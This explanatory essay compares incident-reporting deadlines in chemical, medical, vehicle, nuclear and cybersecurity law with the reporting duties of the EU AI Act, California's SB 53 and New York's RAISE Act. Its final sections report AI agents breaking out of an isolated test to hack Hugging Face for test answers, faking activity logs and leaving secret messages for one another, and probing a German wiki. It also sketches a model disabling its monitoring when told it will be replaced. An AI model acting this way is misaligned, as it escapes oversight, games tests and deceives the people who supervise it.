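When EPA proposed new guidance on reporting contamination in 1993, 49 companies and trade associations sent comments asking for as many "bright lines", or numerical thresholds, as possible. EPA agreed that companies need not report contamination at or below certain official limits, such as those for drinking water. This works only for chemicals that have been studied well enough to have a limit. No health-based limit for PFOA was available when EPA asked DuPont for its data in 1997, and the drinking water had exceeded a guideline that DuPont had set itself.

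Precedents can also help a company make a judgement. EPA has published "status reports" on the information it has received. A 1991 guide, archived by EPA (2015), indexes these reports by type of information, so a company with an unusual rat study can look up how the agency treated similar studies.

A numerical trigger also requires a reliable measurement. Under section 50.46, an operator must compare its model with experiments and estimate the uncertainty, unless it uses a model with features that NRC has specified. Every operator measures changes from the last acceptable model. The same program should also produce the same temperature each time it is run with the same inputs. An engineer can therefore see that correcting one input moves the result by 30°F, even if the true temperature in an accident is uncertain by several times that amount.

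Results from dangerous capability evaluations are less repeatable. Suppose an AI model has a true success rate of 30% on a hacking test, and its developer runs the test twice, with 100 attempts each time. The two measured rates will differ by more than 5 percentage points about 40% of the time, even though the model has not changed. The developer would need about 650 attempts in each run to reduce the chance of such a difference to 5%. A rule that required a report whenever the rate moved by 5 points would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, as well as the tools and prompts, which also affect the score.

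## When the clock starts and how often deadlines are missed

A short reporting deadline can still allow a long delay if the clock starts late. A US car maker must report a defect within five working days of deciding that it affects safety. A US chemical company has 30 days to report a worrying study, counted from when one toxicologist understands the result. In 2014 General Motors (GM) reported a faulty ignition switch five working days after deciding that it was dangerous, but its engineers had first looked into the problem in 2004.

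### Whose knowledge counts

Laws usually start the clock when a company *obtains* information, *becomes aware* of a problem, *reasonably believes* that a product is dangerous or *determines* that it is. A company obtains information when the information arrives, becomes aware of a problem when somebody there recognises it, and may not make a determination until months later. Regulators define these phrases differently, so when the clock starts can depend more on the definition than on which phrase the law uses.

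The law also has to specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. For an ordinary 30-day report on a medical device, FDA counts the knowledge of any employee. EPA counts only the knowledge of employees who can understand what the information means. In the nuclear industry, the final deadline for notifying the regulator runs from when a director or responsible officer learns of the defect, even if other employees knew earlier.

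Some rules also start the clock when a company *should* have known about a problem. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) treats a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by checking its complaints with due care, so leaving complaints unread doesn't delay the deadline.

### One kettle, three deadlines

An invented timeline for the kettle with the wobbly handle shows how much the starting event matters:

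- On 9 March 2027 a quality engineer notices that owners are returning the new model three times as often as the old one.
- On 13 April a handle comes off in the laboratory on the six-thousandth lift.
- On 7 September, after more tests and several meetings, the company's safety committee concludes that the weld is defective and could cause serious burns.

Suppose the law allows ten calendar days. If the clock starts when an employee becomes aware of a possible hazard, the report is due on 19 March. If it starts when the company has grounds for a reasonable belief, probably the date of the laboratory result, the report is due on 23 April. If it starts when the company determines that the kettle is defective, the report is due on 17 September.

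The first and last of these dates are 26 weeks apart. A company that sells 20,000 kettles a week would sell another 520,000 in that time. Cutting the last deadline from ten days to one would bring the report forward by nine days, but starting the clock at reasonable belief would bring it forward by 147 days.

The report in March would contain little more than a return rate and a guess about the weld. A regulator that wanted such reports would need enough staff to sort through them.

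### Ten working days to investigate a consumer product

The US rule on consumer products gives companies limited time to investigate. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to inform CPSC immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The duty applies to importers, distributors and retailers as well as manufacturers. A retailer can meet this duty by writing to the manufacturer and sending CPSC a copy.

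CPSC interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is uncertain whether information is reportable may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days, according to CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*. It can take longer only if it can show that the extra time is reasonable. After the ten days, CPSC presumes that the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have revealed.

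In the kettle example, ten working days from 9 March end on 23 March, and the report is due a day later. The company had not tested the handle by then. But a machine that does one lift every ten seconds can do 6,000 in under 17 hours, so CPSC could argue that a diligent company would have had the result by 23 March. The company might reply that the engineer's news took time to reach anyone who could act on it. CPSC's rules, *16 CFR Part 1115*, ordinarily allow at most five working days for information to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting. It is unclear from the rules whether the ten days start only after that. If the ten days start only then, the report is due on 31 March, which is still more than five months before the committee's decision.

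The rules are stricter about information that a defect could contribute to a death or a grievous injury, such as a severe burn. The company must report this unless it has investigated and determined that the information is not reportable. A company that is still undecided must therefore report.

A company may have to report a product even if nobody has been hurt. Under the rules, companies should consider test reports, quality control data, scientific studies and customers' requests for replacements, so both the return rate and the laboratory result could require a report. However, a product can be dangerous without being defective. A knife can cause serious injury, for example, but it has to be sharp to be useful.

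Several protections limit the harm an early report can do to the company. The company can deny in the report that the product is defective. CPSC generally cannot publish the report unless the company agrees or the agency takes formal action, and it often decides that no corrective action is needed. The company's full report must include a chronological account starting with the first relevant information, which helps CPSC check whether the company reported on time.

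### Sixty days to evaluate a nuclear component

Nuclear companies get longer to evaluate a problem, but if they haven't finished by the deadline, they must still report it to the regulator. eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* gives the procedure under Part 21 of the nuclear regulations, which covers plants and suppliers of their safety-related parts.

Suppose a supplier's laboratory finds that the seal in a valve hardens at a lower temperature than the contract allows. The supplier has 60 days from discovery to evaluate whether this deviation could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report within the 60 days, describing the deviation and stating when it will finish the evaluation.

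If the evaluation finds a defect, the supplier must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days. That person must notify NRC within two days, preferably by fax, and submit a written report within 30 days. If each step takes as long as the rule allows, NRC receives the first notice about 69 days after discovery and the written report after about 97.

A supplier may be unable to judge the danger because it doesn't know how its customers use the valve. It must then inform them within five working days so they can do the evaluation.

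The interim report suits uncertain findings because the regulator learns of a possible problem before the company has decided how serious it is. FDA's drug-trial rule has no equivalent for a sponsor that is still deliberating. Part 21 does leave some room for delay because it defines discovery as the completion of the document that first identifies the deviation. A company that is slow to write up a laboratory result therefore delays the start of the 60 days. The interim report also doesn't limit how long the rest of the evaluation may take, although NRC can ask for more information.

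### GM's ignition switch

The vehicle rule has no comparable limit on deliberation. A manufacturer has to notify NHTSA, the road safety regulator, when it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety. The federal regulation *49 C.F.R. Part 573* requires the report within five working days of that determination. NHTSA can also make the determination itself.

Manufacturers have disputed the number of days allowed. In 1971 the truck maker International Harvester asked NHTSA for 15 days instead of five working days, according to the agency's reply (Carter, 1971, *FMVSR Interpretation*). The company would have gained about a week, far less than the time GM took to make a determination.

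GM used the faulty switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn it out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and cut power to the airbags. GM opened an engineering inquiry into the stalling in November 2004 and closed it a few months later without fixing the switch. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM later hired to investigate, found that GM's engineers had treated the stalling as a customer convenience issue because they didn't realise that it disabled the airbags.

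A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in a 2007 crash report, and a copy went into GM's files. NHTSA also missed the problem. That year it considered investigating airbag failures in Cobalts and similar cars but decided against it.

On 31 January 2014, GM's recall committee decided to recall cars with the ignition switch. The company notified NHTSA on 7 February, five working days later. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

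GM had nevertheless broken the law. In a 1983 case against GM, a federal court held that a manufacturer also has to report when it *should* have determined that a safety defect exists. In May 2014 GM admitted that it had failed to report the switch on time and agreed to pay $35 million, then the maximum civil penalty. The Justice Department concluded in 2015 that some GM employees had known by about spring 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags. GM paid another $900 million to settle the criminal case.

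The court's standard makes it riskier for a manufacturer to postpone a decision deliberately. But the government must work out, often years later, when the evidence became strong enough, and the engineers of 2005 may have sincerely believed the problem was an inconvenience. A ten-day limit like CPSC's would have given GM a specific date by which to investigate. The limit might not have helped in 2004, since an investigation that left out the airbags could have reached the same wrong conclusion, but the trooper's report would have given GM another reason to investigate.

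### Early warnings in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity laws often require phased reports, with a short warning almost at once and an explanation of the cause later.

The EU's NIS2 Directive covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. Member states had to apply it from 18 October 2024, but the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline to write it into national law. The trigger for reporting is a significant incident, meaning one that has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others.

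Suppose a hospital discovers at 8 a.m. on a Monday that criminals have encrypted its patient records. It must send an early warning by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, indicating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. By 8 a.m. on Thursday it must send a fuller notification with an initial assessment of the attack's severity. A final report, including the likely root cause, is due within a month of that notification. If the attack is still going on then, the hospital sends a progress report instead.

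The authorities should reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, so the hospital may get some help. Under the directive, notifying them does not by itself increase the hospital's liability.

For some digital businesses, including cloud providers and online marketplaces, Commission rules treat repeated small incidents as one significant incident if at least two occur within six months, they have the same apparent root cause, and their combined financial loss exceeds €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. For example, a large cloud provider might have three outages within six months from the same faulty update system, each costing €200,000. No single outage would be reportable based on its financial loss alone, but the provider would have to report them together because their combined loss is €600,000.

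The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of products with digital elements, such as home routers. Its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements on 11 December 2027. Once a manufacturer becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product or a severe incident affecting the product's security, it must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the fuller notification.

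A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. If a router maker's own tester finds a flaw that would let a stranger read the owner's messages, the company must fix the flaw but doesn't have to report it within 24 hours. One reason to limit reporting is that a list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. In 2023, dozens of security experts objected even to reporting exploited flaws before a fix was ready, because governments might misuse the information or fail to protect it.

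### The main rules compared

This table shows the first deadline under each rule and whether an aggregate finding or a test finding can trigger it.

| Rule | What triggers a report | What starts the clock | First deadline | Do aggregate or test findings count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug trials | A serious and unexpected suspected reaction, or another significant risk | The sponsor determines that the information qualifies | 15 days | Both |
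| EU medicines on sale | A safety issue that needs urgent attention | The company establishes that the issue qualifies | 3 working days (guidance) | Both |
| US medical devices, ordinary report | A death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Any employee becomes aware | 30 days | Not on their own |
| US medical devices, urgent report | A reportable event that needs action to prevent substantial public harm | A relevant supervisor or reporting employee becomes aware | 5 working days | Aggregate findings, if there has been a reportable event |
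| EU medical devices, serious incidents | A serious incident | The manufacturer becomes aware | 2, 10 or 15 days | Not on their own; trends have a separate rule with no fixed deadline |
| US aircraft makers | A defect that has caused or could cause a listed occurrence | The company determines that it has | 24 hours | Both, once the product has left the quality system |
| EU aviation | An event that endangers, or could endanger, an aircraft or person | An individual becomes aware | 72 hours | Groups of events, in a follow-up analysis |
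| US chemicals | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | An employee who can appreciate it obtains it | 30 days | Both |
| US reactor cooling models | Changes of more than 50°F in the calculated temperature | Not specified | 30 days | Calculations, including the sum of small changes |
| US nuclear components (Part 21) | A defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | The company documents a deviation | 60 days to evaluate it or send an interim report | Both, if they reveal a deviation |
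| US consumer products | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of hazard | An employee who can appreciate it obtains it | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate | Both |
| US vehicles | A safety-related defect | The manufacturer determines, or should have determined, that it exists | 5 working days | Both, once they lead to a determination |
| NIS2 | A significant cybersecurity incident | The organisation becomes aware | 24 hours | Repeated incidents, for some digital businesses |
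| Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited vulnerability or severe incident | The manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours | Not a flaw found only in testing |

Medical device manufacturers in the EU have 2 days to report a serious public health threat, 10 days to report a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 15 days to report any other serious incident, according to Bernaus and Bournissen.

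The shortest deadlines in the table mostly start after an event has happened or the company has reached a conclusion. Rules that cover test findings and start the clock before a formal conclusion tend to allow more time, such as 30 days for chemicals and 60 for nuclear components. Of these, the consumer-product rule allows the least time, at 11 working days including the investigation.

### How often reports are late

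Reports can be late even when the deadline is clear. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million initial reports that FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. It compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date FDA received the report.

Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports within the required 30 days of learning of the event, 4.5% within 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% later than that. The remaining 15.5% had a missing or invalid date, so it is unknown whether they were late. *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, an announcement from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, includes these undated reports in its count of over 1.2 million that missed the deadline. About 600,000 reports are known to be late, or 16% of those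 with usable dates.

A longer deadline would not help much, because two thirds of the late reports took more than six months to arrive. With 180 days instead of 30, manufacturers would have submitted 89% of dated reports on time, up from 84%.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. According to AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), Everhart said that late reports tended to arrive all at once, which suggested that manufacturers might be "sitting on this information, maybe not in a nefarious way". Becton Dickinson, whose infusion pumps were among the devices with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that the reports came from a review of two million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, and were not delayed reports of customer complaints.

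This explanation is plausible, but it also shows why the starting event matters. The records went back to 2018, so some of those reports were about two years late if a company becomes aware of a malfunction when a technician writes it down. They may have been on time if it becomes aware only when somebody reviews the record and recognises a reportable event, but under that interpretation a company could delay its deadline by not reviewing its records.

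Drug companies did somewhat better under a shorter deadline. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) covers more than 1.6 million expedited drug reports that FDA received from January 2004 to June 2014. Companies had 15 days from first receiving the information, and about 10% of the reports were late. Part of the difference could arise because a drug company usually receives a side-effect report on a definite day, whereas a device maker may have to recognise a malfunction in a repair record. But the studies cover different products and years, so they don't show that the starting event caused the difference.

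Drug companies took more than 90 days to send almost 6% of reports that involved a death, compared with 4% of other reports, according to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015). *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reports that the researchers thought companies might be spending extra time verifying deaths, though the rule does not allow extra time for this. A researcher at Tufts University told BioPharma Dive that speed should not take priority over accuracy. Staged reporting, as used in cybersecurity, would avoid this conflict by letting a company report a death at once and correct the details later.

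In the device study, by contrast, only 7% of death reports were known to be late, compared with 14% of all reports. The comparison is uncertain because manufacturers often misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices.

Both studies probably underestimate the problem. They rely on dates that companies supply, and Andrews notes that FDA has sent letters to drug companies for changing receipt dates and for downgrading serious events to avoid the deadline. The studies also omit reports that companies never sent. Everhart suggests requiring manufacturers to state when they learned of the event and fining companies that are repeatedly late.

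Neither study measured how quickly companies report aggregate findings. The five-day rule for devices covers some of these findings, but FDA's public database doesn't identify the reports that fall under it. FDA also warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that the device reports are not intended for evaluating changes in event rates. The agency therefore depends partly on manufacturers to notice and report such changes.

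Deadlines that start with a determination are even harder to study, because the clock starts when the company makes an internal decision. A researcher who compared the date of GM's recall decision with the date of its notice to NHTSA would have counted the ignition-switch report as on time. To find the delay, the researcher would have needed the engineering records from 2004, or a chronology like the one CPSC requires.

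## What enacted AI laws require developers to report

Suppose a developer's evaluators find that a new AI model can break into a well-defended company network in 30 of 100 attempts. Nobody has misused the model, and it has stayed inside the test environment. The advanced AI laws passed by the EU, California, New York and Illinois don't require the developer to report that result urgently. The developer may have to describe it later, in a document it publishes at release or files every few months.

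Urgent deadlines apply only to incidents, and US states define "incident" narrowly. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents when they hacked another company, and California officials concluded that the state's reporting law did not cover the attack.

### Who has to report, and how fast

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that figure or the provider learns that it will. This trigger is as easy to check as the 50°F rule for reactor models, but it measures the size of the training run, which is a poor guide to what the model can do.

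Article 55 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). It sets no deadline in days. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines in its Safety and Security chapter. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the company learns of its model's involvement. It must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm.

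California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same thresholds. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day, though many of its duties begin only in 2028. It resembles the other two laws but adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

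All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define the term identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). This table compares the laws under which incident reporting begins by January 2027.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | What starts the clock | First deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
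| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | A serious incident | The provider learns of its model's involvement (under the Code) | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
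| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In both states the penalties apply only to large developers, according to National Law Review's guides *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and *New York RAISE Act*. A smaller frontier developer therefore must report incidents but does not face these fines if it fails to.

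The difference between the EU and California penalties grows with the size of the company. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the EU maximum is $600 million, or 600 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, which legislators cut to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

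### One death or more than fifty

Article 3(49) of the EU Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms. DLA Piper (2025) lists them as a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Even an alarming evaluation result or a near miss falls outside this definition, because it has not led to any of these harms.

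The law firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The clause on fundamental rights may be the broadest, because it requires no physical injury. If an AI agent broke into a clinic's computers and copied patient files, it might infringe the patients' right to data protection even if nobody's treatment suffered. The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches, which includes the theft of a model, does not appear in the Act's list, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a breach without further harm is not reportable.

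The states' definition of a critical safety incident has four clauses:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

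The clause on weights requires a report only if someone is injured. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have nothing to report under that clause until someone was injured. A company that had signed the EU Code would have to report the same theft within five days.

The clause on catastrophic risk is even narrower. SB 53 defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. If a criminal used a chatbot to plan a poisoning that killed three people,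 none of the four state clauses would apply. In the EU, the developer might have to report the deaths, because an AI system may have indirectly led to them.

The words "single incident" also exclude many aggregate findings. If AI agents carried out 400 separate thefts of $3 million each, the total loss would be $1.2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. A developer that discovered the pattern would have no duty to report it under this clause.

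The 24-hour duty has a related weakness. It applies only when a developer discovers that an event that already counts as a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a developer learned that thieves had stolen its model and planned to attack a hospital, the clause on weights would not apply until someone was injured. The developer might well call the police anyway, but SB 53 would not require it to.

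Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and it exempts behaviour that a developer deliberately tries to provoke. For example, an evaluator might tell a model that engineers are about to replace it, give it access to the controls of the monitoring software, and see whether it switches the software off. If it does, the developer has no duty to report, because the evaluation was designed to elicit that behaviour. The exemption does not apply if the model switches off the monitoring during an ordinary programming test, even though that test is also an evaluation.

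One argument for the exemption is that a developer that tests for deception a thousand times should expect to find some, and a duty to report each instance could discourage it from testing. But the exemption also lets the developer withhold the results of the tests most likely to reveal a deceptive model. The clause covers only deception, so it does not apply to a finding that a model can help an amateur make a nerve agent, regardless of where the evidence comes from.

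California's legislators chose this narrow scope. According to the Assembly committee's list of late changes, they limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Fifteen days or 72 hours

California's SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. The reporting section doesn't define discovery. Suppose an engineer reads logs on 8 March and sees that a model has been deleting records of its own activity. If that counts as discovering a critical safety incident, the report is due by 23 March. But an incident under the clause on deception has to demonstrate increased catastrophic risk, so the company could argue that it discovered the incident only in April, when its safety committee concluded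 that the deletions demonstrated such a risk.

New York's rule leaves less room for that argument. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that it has, so a company cannot extend the deadline just by delaying its decision. If the logs are enough to establish that belief, the report is due at 10 a.m. on Thursday 11 March. The company could still argue that the logs alone didn't support a reasonable belief about catastrophic risk.

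Neither state's reporting deadline starts to run until the company has reviewed the evidence. After the attack by OpenAI's agents, the AI company Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A misconfiguration had connected the supposedly isolated tests to the internet. If those had been critical safety incidents, California's 15 days would have run from the discovery. A company that never searched its runs would have faced no deadline, as with the device makers' old repair records.

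The report can be very short. California and New York require it to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and to say whether the event was associated with internal use of the model. Developers may add information later. The FDA expects much more detail from a drug company that reports a pattern.

### Where evaluation results go

Evaluation results reach regulators through other documents. In the EU, the most important is the *Model Report*, which contains a company's evaluation results and its reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable. A company that has signed the Code must give the AI Office this report by the time it places a model on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report first, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later.

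The Code also requires signatories to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the risks are acceptable. An evaluation after release could do that. For example, a company might call a model safe because it failed a hacking test, then find that the model passes when given better tools. Of all the duties in these four laws and the Code, this one is closest to the triggers in drug and chemical law, because a test finding is enough and the company doesn't have to be certain. But the company only has to complete the update within a reasonable time. For its most capable models on the market, it must generally send an updated report at least every six months.

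A company that has not signed the Code must find another way to show that it complies with the Act. It still has to keep technical documentation that includes its evaluation results, and the AI Office can ask to see it.

California and New York require developers to publish *transparency reports* before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. In California, the developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability after release does not have to publish another transparency report until it next releases a new or substantially modified model.

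Transparency reports do not cover models that a developer keeps for its own use, so large developers in California must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. New York's current guidance requires such summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, though a developer can agree on a different schedule with the state.

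An evaluation of what criminals could do with a model is not obviously an assessment of the risk from internal use. A developer could decide that the nerve agent result matters only if it releases the model, and leave it out of the summary. Another problem, identified by Arnold and Llerena, is that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers internal-use risk, but the developers write these frameworks themselves.

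The hacking result from the start of this section shows how long reporting through these channels can take. Suppose the evaluators obtain it on 12 January 2027. The company uses the model internally from that day, includes the result in its internal-use assessment, and releases the model in the US and the EU on 1 June.

| Document | When it is due | Days after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report under any of the laws | Not required | – |
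| California internal-use summary, on a three-month schedule | By about 12 April | Up to 90 |
| New York internal-use summary | 30 April | 108 |
| California and New York transparency reports | 1 June | 140 |
| EU Model Report | 1 June, or 22 June after an interim report | 140 or 161 |

A chemical company that obtained a similarly worrying rat study on 12 January would have to report it by 11 February. If the AI company decided never to release its model, it would have to submit only the two internal-use summaries.

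An employee might also report the result to a government. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Unlike the toxicologist in a chemical company, they have no personal duty to report under this provision.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

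In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and had put the agents in an environment without internet access. From 9 July the agents found a previously unknown flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

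OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

On 10 August a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or suffered bodily injury, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could have applied.

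In July, Arnold and Llerena found every part of that clause uncertain. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear from public accounts whether they had tried to hide this. The exemption for evaluations probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive the company. They thought the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy, because the attack did limited financial harm and injured nobody.

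In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published more evidence of deception from an investigation. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is arguably a deceptive technique to subvert the developer's monitoring. California's officials had given their opinion about two weeks before these findings became public.

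Hundreds of agents had just carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the behaviours that SB 53 lists. A cautious developer could conclude that this demonstrated a higher catastrophic risk, while a less cautious one could reply that stealing the answers to a test is very different from killing 50 people. The developer makes this judgement first, and may need an investigation as long as METR's to make it properly. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to know the answers before it files the report that is supposed to help provide them.

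A European Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

California later learned that the breach was one of many. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to its attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than the company had disclosed publicly. Eighty losses of control are a serious aggregate finding, even if most were trivial. But SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and has no clause for a large number of harmless ones. The EU's trend rule for medical devices, by contrast, is meant for that kind of pattern.

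### A German wiki and an Australian health portal

Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

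That is fewer than five edits per agent, and a single edit on a little-used wiki would hardly be worth reporting. The finding was that thousands of agents had found a way to communicate outside the company. No US state's definition covers such a finding unless it also involves injury or amounts to deception that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the wiki case.

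The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when it arrived. OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks when the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Whether the report was late depends on which deadline applied. If the agents' attempts to exploit the site were a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code gave OpenAI five days to report them. If they were not, and the agents did no serious harm, the Code sets no obvious deadline, and OpenAI may not have had to report at all.

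OpenAI did not, however, file a formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report. An informal conversation gives the AI Office some of the same information as a formal report, but it doesn't commit the company to a written account that the Office can check later.

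In August, OpenAI learned of an incident involving its agents and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. A 72-hour limit would have required an earlier report. California's 15-day limit would have required one too, unless OpenAI learned of the incident on or after 26 August.

These limits would apply only if the incident met a legal definition, and entering a government portal does not by itself meet the states' definition. The reports would have gone to California or New York, whose reporting rules do not require a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agents entered. Under the EU Act, reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. Australia would have had to rely on one of these recipients to pass the information on.

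### Models that nobody outside the company can use

The EU Act generally excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it had never released, so the company could argue that Article 55 did not apply. Hardwareluxx reports that experts consider the Act inapplicable to these incidents for that reason. It is unclear whether the exception for real-world testing applies, because OpenAI had meant to keep the test isolated.

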